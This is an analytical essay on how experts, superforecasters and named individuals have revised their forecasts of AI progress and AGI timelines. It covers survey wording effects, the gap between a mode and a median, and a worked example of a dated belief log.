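People who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than people who did badly. This makes it hard to use the AI results to decide whose view of the century to trust. Another batch of questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

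### Does a low forecast show a failure to revise?

A forecaster can badly underestimate AI and still have responded correctly to every piece of evidence. Suppose two people see a result that is ten times as likely if the scaling hypothesis is true as if it is false. Anna gave the hypothesis a 1% chance beforehand and moves to 9%, as Bayes' rule requires. Ben started at 60% and should move to 94%, but he moves only to 80%, as if the result were less than three times as likely under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis turns out to be true, Ben will look far-sighted and Anna stubborn, even though only Anna revised correctly. Any mistake Anna made was in her starting estimate of 1%.

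The superforecasters' 2.3% is a single figure, like Anna's 9%. It combines what they thought before they paid much attention to AI with whatever they had learned by 2022. To judge how well they revise, we would need their forecasts from before and after some piece of evidence, and some idea of how strong that evidence was. A 2.3% forecast can also be reasonable even if the event happens, although four misses in the same direction make bad luck a less convincing explanation.

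Repeated misses are better evidence that forecasters failed to learn, as long as they had time to learn from the earlier ones. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which paid forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the middle of 2022. They expected the best score to be about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50% and 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on only one benchmark, which measured whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them. The jump on MATH was public for most of the 2022 tournament, but its participants still underestimated progress on that benchmark.

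A more recent survey had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. These experts had years of earlier surprises to learn from, so a bad prior is a less convincing explanation for their error. But they may have known little about this test. The pattern suggests that experts as a group have been slow to learn, but because the three sets of forecasters were different people, it doesn't show that any individual expert was.

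Another group was much better at forecasting where AI would stand at the end of 2025. These 421 people answered a survey that Epoch AI reviewed. About a third of them answered before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. The starting points in the table include o3's scores where available.

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts set the score of 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
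| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

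The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks, too low on Cybench and far too low on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion. They also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did.

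The accuracy of the 2025 forecasts doesn't show that forecasters had learned from their mistakes in 2022. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of three. The organisers had recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter about AI, and half of them expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who already expected fast progress didn't have to change their minds to forecast 2025 accurately.

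The survey was also poor evidence about when such machines will arrive. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reports that people who expected them by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. A person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect the machines to arrive later, because she thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things.

### Months of argument and little movement

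The 2022 tournament also tested revision more directly, because participants argued with one another and could change their forecasts. The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

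In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they think, and do so more freely when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

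Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One said that a comment thread was a poor place to change anyone's mind, and that he had kept wanting to set up calls. Another said he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by then. He also barely got to know his team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

A smaller project in the spring of 2023 removed some of those obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell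 from 25% to 20%.

Measured in odds, the two groups shifted by similar amounts, although the raw probabilities make it look as if only the worried group moved. The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2 and the worried group's fell by a factor of 1.33. Both shifts were tiny compared with the disagreement between the groups, whose odds differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and 210 at the end. Some of that narrowing had nothing to do with the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

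Were the participants being unreasonable? They also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. The institute gives an example of a fairly useful crux for someone who puts the risk at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, those figures average 25%, as the martingale property requires. But the best crux the two sides shared was whether outside evaluators would find dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, and on average its answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5.

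The participants did not expect the next few years to settle their disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would probably exceed people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. People with such different priors can agree about all the evidence and still reach very different conclusions, and they have little reason to change their views when they hear an argument they already knew. This explains the 2023 result at least as well as a search for confirming evidence does, though it doesn't show that either starting point was sensible.

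### Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind

Some people say they changed their minds a great deal, and a few have explained why. Fortune (2023) reported in May that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown gives two of Hinton's reasons. Models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a human brain, but he thought they contained a thousand times as much knowledge as a person has. And when one copy of a model learns something, all the other copies can have it too, whereas people have to teach one another slowly.

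How much GPT-4 knew was new evidence in 2023, but Hinton was well placed to know long before then that identical copies of a neural network can share what they learn. He seems to have seen the importance of this advantage only when the models became good enough for it to matter. It can be sensible to revise a view after working out what old knowledge implies.

The danger wasn't new to Hinton either. In 2015 he had said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Lambert asked him what had changed since then, he said it was the speed (*Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*, 2023). In 2015 he had thought that AI wouldn't match the brain until at least 2070. He added that people care much more about what will happen in their children's lifetime. The earlier date could therefore have made him more alarmed even if his view of the danger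 had stayed the same.

His own account suggests that the danger had not merely become more vivid to him. "Emotionally, I don't believe what I'm saying," he told Lambert, and said he believed it only intellectually.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had seen the same models and did not change his mind. He still thought they lacked an understanding of how the world works, and on that view a chatbot's fluency is little evidence that human-level AI is near. He also complained that Hinton had been thinking about the question for only a couple of months.

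### Douglas Hofstadter's long retreat

Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind looked just as sudden to people who knew him from his published criticism of GPT-3, but he had been worried for a long time. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that he had once expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. Now part of him expected it in five years and part of him in twenty, and he was terrified. He had already told a room of Google engineers in May 2014 that their work terrified him, according to a 2019 book by his former student, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

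By then, computers' success at music had disappointed Hofstadter, as their success at chess had. EMI, a program by the composer David Cope, imitated the styles of famous composers. Hofstadter once had a pianist play two mazurkas to an audience at a leading music school, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and asked which was which. Many of the composition and theory teachers there got it wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had speculated that computers would not write beautiful music for a long time, and he told Mitchell that he would have staked his life on it. The result was strong evidence against that published belief, and he treated it as such.

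In the interview *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter told Kim he had decided long ago that symbols have meaning when they reliably keep track of things in the world. A program he wrote in the 1960s strung words together at random, so its sentences meant nothing. ChatGPT still talked nonsense sometimes, and he had seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails for n = 1. But most of what it wrote was coherent, so by his own standard he had to start granting it meaning and some degree of thinking. This is a better revision than most because he hadn't invented the standard to fit the chatbot.

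He was also surprised that signals in a language model pass through the network in only one direction. He had believed that deep thinking needed loops, and loops were central to his theory of the self. Such surprising evidence ought to change a person's mind, but it counted against his theory less than he supposed, because a language model reads back everything it has written before it chooses the next word, which is a kind of loop.

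### Language researchers before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shocked many people who worked on natural language processing. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues describe "an existential crisis" among them in *First Tragedy, then Parse*. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers, and several said they had seen the evidence before ChatGPT's release. They were looking back over several years, so hindsight may have made some of their accounts too neat.

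Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked the entries to a well-known set of language benchmarks. After 2018 he saw that more and more of the record scores came from applying old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Like most of his colleagues, he had assumed that transformers would need new breakthroughs to get much better, but he gradually stopped believing it. No single result seems to have changed his mind. He was adding up many pieces of weak evidence, which the card experiments suggest people do badly.

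Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, prepared some logic questions that he expected GPT-3 to fail, so that he could show his group that it had only memorised its answers. It kept passing, and he had to tell them that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". He had said in advance what he expected and why, so he learned something from the result. He would have learned more if he had also worked out how many of the questions a good memoriser could answer.

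Chris Callison-Burch, at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on the subjects of his students' dissertations. He found he could probably reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and had what he called a career-existential crisis. When ChatGPT came out two years later, he was prepared, although he hadn't predicted it. For someone with his experience, ChatGPT was only modest further evidence about what language models could do. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the same university, had also been impressed by GPT-3. But when he read a survey of the field in the summer of 2022, he thought the people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence were crazy, and he dismissed them until ChatGPT appeared.

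Other reactions had more to do with how vivid an example was. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton, was flattered when a student brought her what looked like one of her papers and asked some questions about it. She had ten minutes before class, so she leafed through it without reading every line. The student then burst out laughing and told her that ChatGPT had written it in her style. An imitation that survives a quick skim is weak evidence about AI for someone who already knows what GPT-3 could do, but it is much harder to forget than a benchmark score.

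ChatGPT also changed researchers' plans. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, said that many of the problems people had been working on disappeared in a day. At a conference the following week, people asked whether it would be the last one in their field. A doctoral student who drops a project because a product now does the same job is responding sensibly to new facts, but her decision is very weak evidence of whether she thinks the method will lead to AGI.

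Older researchers had seen something like this before. Saphra and colleagues compare the shock with the period that began in 2005, when very large statistical models, built by counting short sequences of words, transformed machine translation. The 26 researchers interviewed by Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* described repeating cycles in their field and some unprecedented changes. Researchers who remember 2005 have a base rate to start from, since the models that became dominant then did not lead to general intelligence. But that base rate comes from very few cases, and they can give it too little or too much weight.

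## How can changes of view be recorded reliably?

The language researchers who explained how ChatGPT had changed their minds were recalling beliefs from several years earlier. People are bad at this because of hindsight bias, which makes it hard to remember how uncertain an outcome looked before they knew it.

In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more likely. He gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

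Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested memory directly. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, Fischhoff and Beyth asked the students to reproduce their estimates. For events they believed had happened, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

Hindsight bias affects how much people learn from a success, as well as how much credit they claim. Suppose the forecaster who was waiting for the month of experiments sees a success and afterwards honestly believes she had half expected it, remembering her likelihoods of 20% and 5% as 40% and 25%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.6, so her credence rises from 30% to only 41%, instead of 63%.

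Writing the figures down beforehand prevents this. But readers of the record can still misjudge how far opinion has moved if the definition, the wording of the question or the people answering changed between entries.

### Surveys that ask different people each time

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest series of forecasts by AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares its 2023 round with those of 2016 and 2022. In each round, respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast put the chance of this at 50% by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023.

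So researchers apparently changed their minds very little in the six years that included GPT-3, and then a great deal in the year after ChatGPT. Some of that change is probably real, but the dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. The much later date mentioned earlier, 2116, comes from the same 2023 survey but is for every occupation instead of every task. Yet a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. The occupations question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions said "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the occupations figure as one that requires economic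 deployment.

A smaller change in wording also affects the answers. Half of the participants gave the number of years until an event had a 50% chance of having happened, and the other half gave its chance of happening within a fixed number of years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports that for machines that can do every task, the raw median answer was 20 years in the first group, while the second group's median chance within 20 years was 30%. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the 50% date was 17 years away with one wording and 34 with the other.

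The 2022 and 2023 figures average the two wordings in the same way, so the change between those years is more trustworthy than either date. Even the longer of the two estimates in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

The choice of statistics can reverse the apparent direction of change. Adamczewski merged the answers about tasks and occupations and took the median of the probabilities people gave for each year, where Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. This changed the 50% date for 2023 to 2073. Comparing that with the previous year's 2060 would suggest that researchers had moved their dates 13 years later, when the like-for-like comparison shows them 13 years earlier. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice and would rather report a range. That analysis gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by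 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range still hides a lot of disagreement, since the middle half of the researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

The respondents had changed too. In 2022 the organisers wrote to authors from two leading AI publication venues, and 738 people took part. In 2023 they wrote to authors from six, and 2,778 took part, about 15% of those contacted. A survey's average can move when different people answer, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80 of a survey's 100 respondents work in a field where everyone gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance, and the other 20 work in a field where everyone gives it 60%. The average is 28%. If the next survey has 50 people from each field, the average will be 40%.

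Grace and colleagues found that the wider invitation list had no notable effect. But because most participants were new, the surveys can't show how many researchers changed their minds, or by how much. A 13-year shift could come from a few people changing their estimates a lot or many changing them slightly. Participants in both years were also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and the expected dates for these moved earlier by only one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

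The latest published forecasts in the series are from autumn 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a fourth survey, run in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. However, a researcher can come to hold that policy opinion without changing her view of when AGI will arrive.

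### A panel that asks the same people again

Researchers have to ask the same people twice to find out how individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and specialists in AI policy. Participants also write down the reasons for their answers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

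In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each participant spread their probability over the levels. The institute asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their average forecasts:

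| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Surveying new people each time would have missed these larger changes, because the rises and falls largely cancelled out in the average.

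Summarizing the same answers by each person's most likely level makes the change look larger. The share of experts who rated "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century". But a person's most likely level can change when their beliefs barely do, for example if they move from 41% on level 7 and 40% on level 8 to the reverse.

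The panel reduces the problem of changing membership, but people still answering after nine months may differ from those who dropped out. The averages also don't show whether a change of 0.2 of a level was too small, since that depends on how likely each person had thought the year's results would be. The second survey closed months before the mathematical proofs of October and November, so it can't show how experts responded to them.

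The institute also asked about AGI in the 2026 survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. For someone who gave exactly those answers, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%. The 75% date, which also assumes agreement before 2100, was 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. A headline that called 2050 the median date would be about seven years too early. The post also describes AGI in two ways. In the main text, it is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. In a footnote, the standard is higher, and the system has to beat top human performance on the vast majority of such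 tasks.

Even the day someone answered could matter. Participants forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Someone who answered 3.4 hours in April was predicting that the best result would more than double, while someone who gave the same answer on 10 May was predicting an increase of only 18 minutes.

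Another of the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked what would follow if AI progressed rapidly. The median expert gave a one in ten chance that advanced economies would then be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050. Because such answers assume rapid progress, they don't record whether anyone has come to expect it.

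### The scenario question and its correction

One question from the first survey caused a dispute about what the answers meant. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

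Critics on an online forum pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Someone who is sure that progress will be patchy, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, answers 23%. Someone who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel will choose that scenario, and otherwise expects nobody to choose it, might also answer 23%, the average of the possible votes, or might answer 0%, the most likely vote.

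The critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a working day, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less still had to choose one of the three scenarios. One of the survey's designers replied that participants understood they were choosing the closest match, and that asking about the panel's later vote made it possible to reward accurate answers. The designer also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

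The institute changed its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If the institute repeats the question with the same wording, a rise in that expected share could still be informative. But the institute originally called the 23% a "chance", and a reader who compares it with a true probability from another survey would be comparing two different things.

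### The forecast about a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving one of them by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

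The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so the event happened in November 2026, about 14 years before the deadline. On a simple scoring of the 2040 question, the median expert was not very wrong, since she thought the event more likely than not and it happened. But the timing was a surprise. If she had spread her 60% over the period with the same chance each year, she would have given the event about an 8% chance of happening by late November 2026, and less if she expected AI to get better at mathematics over time.

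Researchers in the 2023 survey had expected this to take much longer. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing problems of this kind within 27 years, by about 2050, and a 50% chance of producing theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal within 22 years.

A forecaster who records only a distant date can be badly surprised and still have a respectable record. It is better to write down probabilities for several dates, including some in the near future.

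The result also depends on the forecast's wording. Under "substantially assist", it doesn't matter that a mathematician guided Claude for months, which was Gary Marcus's objection to treating the proof as a sign of AGI. A forecast that said "solve without help" would have a different result. One that said "win the prize" would still be unresolved, because the Clay Institute requires publication and then at least two years for mathematicians to examine the proof.

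### Two forecasters' dates since 2018

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a leading superforecaster, have published more of their changes of mind than almost anyone else. They helped write AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, has collected their median dates for AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

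| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The table's first two medians, 2070 and 2050, are later guesses at what Kokotajlo's recorded probabilities implied. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of machines matching people by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. That is a modest revision, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, but the table shows it as a 20-year shift. Some of the change down the column also comes from changes in what was being forecast. The November 2020 entry was for a "point of no return", and one from 2023 was for automating 99% of fully remote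 jobs.

Lifland says he revised his view in 2022 because he had badly underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU. But he says he forgets exactly why his median moved from 2050 to 2038, and suggests it was probably because of GPT-4. He also forgets why it then moved to 2035, though he thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. These two changes took 15 years off his median, more than any later revision in the table. If he doesn't know what caused them, he can't check whether he later counted the same evidence again.

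In 2025, both men moved their dates later. Kokotajlo found an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convincing, but suspected that a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland corrected mistakes in a forecasting model and lowered his estimate of how much AI was helping researchers.

In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a different milestone, the Automated Coder, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Between January and April, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier.

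Some of their reasons were new evidence, such as the length of the tasks the latest models could complete. But Kokotajlo also changed an auxiliary assumption. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he lowered his estimate of what an Automated Coder must be able to do, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. Listing this change separately lets others accept the evidence but dispute the assumption.

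By August, the medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 and January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo had become more confident because three ways of making the estimate gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards the dates they already believed. The medians also don't show how uncertain Lifland was. He gave the milestone a 10% chance by June 2027 and reached 90% only in 2070. The forecasts now assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Earlier ones had been unclear about this, so part of any change since then could come from the assumption.

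The largest recent change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there was no deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. In the November update, the forecasters' probabilities of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

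Lifland and colleagues' main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They worked out that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

That figure is valuable because they recorded it in advance, so hindsight couldn't change it. They then discarded the model's simulated futures that didn't match the speed-up. In the remaining futures, the median date for the milestone was February 2027. This is Bayesian updating by elimination, and it relies on the remaining futures matching the speed-up for the right reasons. A model that gave what happened a probability under 4% may be wrong, and they couldn't establish why it had failed. They therefore also extended several simple trends,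 which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. METR's speed-up figure was itself an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

### How newspapers compared a mode with a median

Kokotajlo's best-known date, 2027, came from the title of *AI 2027*. It was his mode, the single most likely year for the events in the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that his median had moved to 2028 while 2027 was still the most likely year.

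The mode and the median can be much further apart. If a researcher gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already, the coming year is always the most likely one, because AGI can only arrive in a later year if it hasn't come before. At the start of 2027, her mode is 2027 and her median is mid-2040. A year later, if AGI hasn't arrived, her median is mid-2041. A journalist who compared the old mode with the new median would report a delay of 14 years, even though her median had moved by only one year.

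Several newspapers made this mistake when they covered the forecasting model that the AI Futures Project released at the end of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's output from median inputs. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. All four attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although a note there explained that they were based on Lifland's inputs. Some articles also implied that Kokotajlo had been confident about 2027.

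The project accepts part of the blame, because it hadn't made its old medians or its new mode easy to find. Kokotajlo's views had changed in the direction the newspapers reported. His median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months, a substantial revision but much smaller than readers would have supposed.

Mistakes like this can last a long time. In October 2026, Voss still wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026) that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. Voss had both years wrong, and Kokotajlo had been moving his dates earlier since the spring.

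### Many forecasters changing direction

Other forecasters reversed direction too, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. The April 2026 chart of changing forecasts mentioned earlier follows people who had published at least two AGI dates with some indication of their uncertainty. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 most moved them later, including Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

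Following named people avoids the problem of changing membership, which was one reason for making the chart. But one of its lines is the Metaculus community forecast, whose contributors do change. The chart's maker also gives three warnings. The forecasters define AGI differently, and some changed their definition between forecasts. The chart groups the forecasts into four periods, so a forecast from August 2025 appears under "late 2025". The ranges around each date are partly guesses, because people expressed their uncertainty in different ways.

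The unanimity of early 2026 is also less striking than it sounds, because "everyone who changed their date" excludes anyone who looked at the same evidence and kept theirs. People are more likely to publish a forecast when their view has changed. The chart is good evidence that several well-known forecasters changed direction twice, but weak evidence of how forecasters in general responded.

Writing down numbers makes it easier to see where a forecast was wrong. In March 2025, Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked that article against the next 18 months. His general claim, that all the main sources of progress would keep working until 2028, had held up so far. But he had also given figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the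 trend continued, and those were too low. If he had published only the general claim, he could have counted his forecast as simply right.

### A belief log

A belief log is a dated list of someone's forecasts, with the reason for each change. In an invented example, a forecaster makes her first entry on 1 January 2027, using the panel's definition of AGI.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | By 31 December 2030 a company will sell an AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. |
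| Resolution rule | Five economists, named here, vote in January 2031, and the majority decides. A system that a government has banned from sale still counts. |
| Credence | 30% |
| Next test | In a contest ending in June 2027, experts pass an AI's work on at least seven of ten research projects that no program can grade. |
| Chance of a pass | 60% if the claim is true, 20% if it is false |
| Planned change | To 56% after a pass, to 18% after a failure |

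The resolution rule is often the hardest part to write. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without saying exactly what would count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a definition precise enough to test and puts the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%. It also describes what should happen along the way if the prediction is on course, so readers can learn something before the deadline.

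The planned changes follow from the other figures by Bayes' rule, and she should check whether she believes them. If she can't imagine being at 56% after a pass, then either her 30% or one of her likelihoods is wrong, and it is better to find that out in January than in July. She can also check that her credences after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the chance of each, average to her present 30%. Her overall chance of a pass is 32%, and 32% × 56% plus 68% × 18% comes to about 30%.

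She then adds a line each time her credence changes.

| Date | Credence | Reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 30% | First entry | |
| 3 March 2027 | 27% | She had forgotten the limit on cost. | Rethinking |
| 30 June 2027 | 53% | An AI passed eight projects. She used the likelihoods from January. | New evidence |
| 12 July 2027 | 43% | Three of the projects turned out to resemble published work. She now thinks a pass had a 30% chance if the claim is false. | Changed assumption |

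People most easily deceive themselves when they revise a likelihood after seeing the result, as she did in the July entry. The revision is legitimate if she has learned something about the test that others can check. Because she kept the 30 June entry, anyone can see that the new assumption lowered her credence by ten points, and can ask whether she would have examined the projects so closely if the AI had failed. If she had waited until July and written only "43%, AI did well in the contest", nobody else would know about the revision, and she would forget it herself within a year.

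A written expectation can also expose a mistake that its author would otherwise miss. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares the length of software jobs that AI can do when the results are easy to check with the length of jobs it can do in METR's standard tests. Its author had expected the easily checked jobs to be about four times as long, but found that they were about twenty times as long. The earlier figure was in a published post, so the size of the error was clear.

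When researchers record why they changed a view, they should include the evidence that pointed the other way. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) does this. Its author thought that the year's results made a steady trend easier to trust, which favoured full automation of AI research by 2033. But the author gave more weight to the fact that unusually fast progress, which had a fair chance of happening in 2025, hadn't come. A reader who disagrees can say which consideration they would weigh differently.

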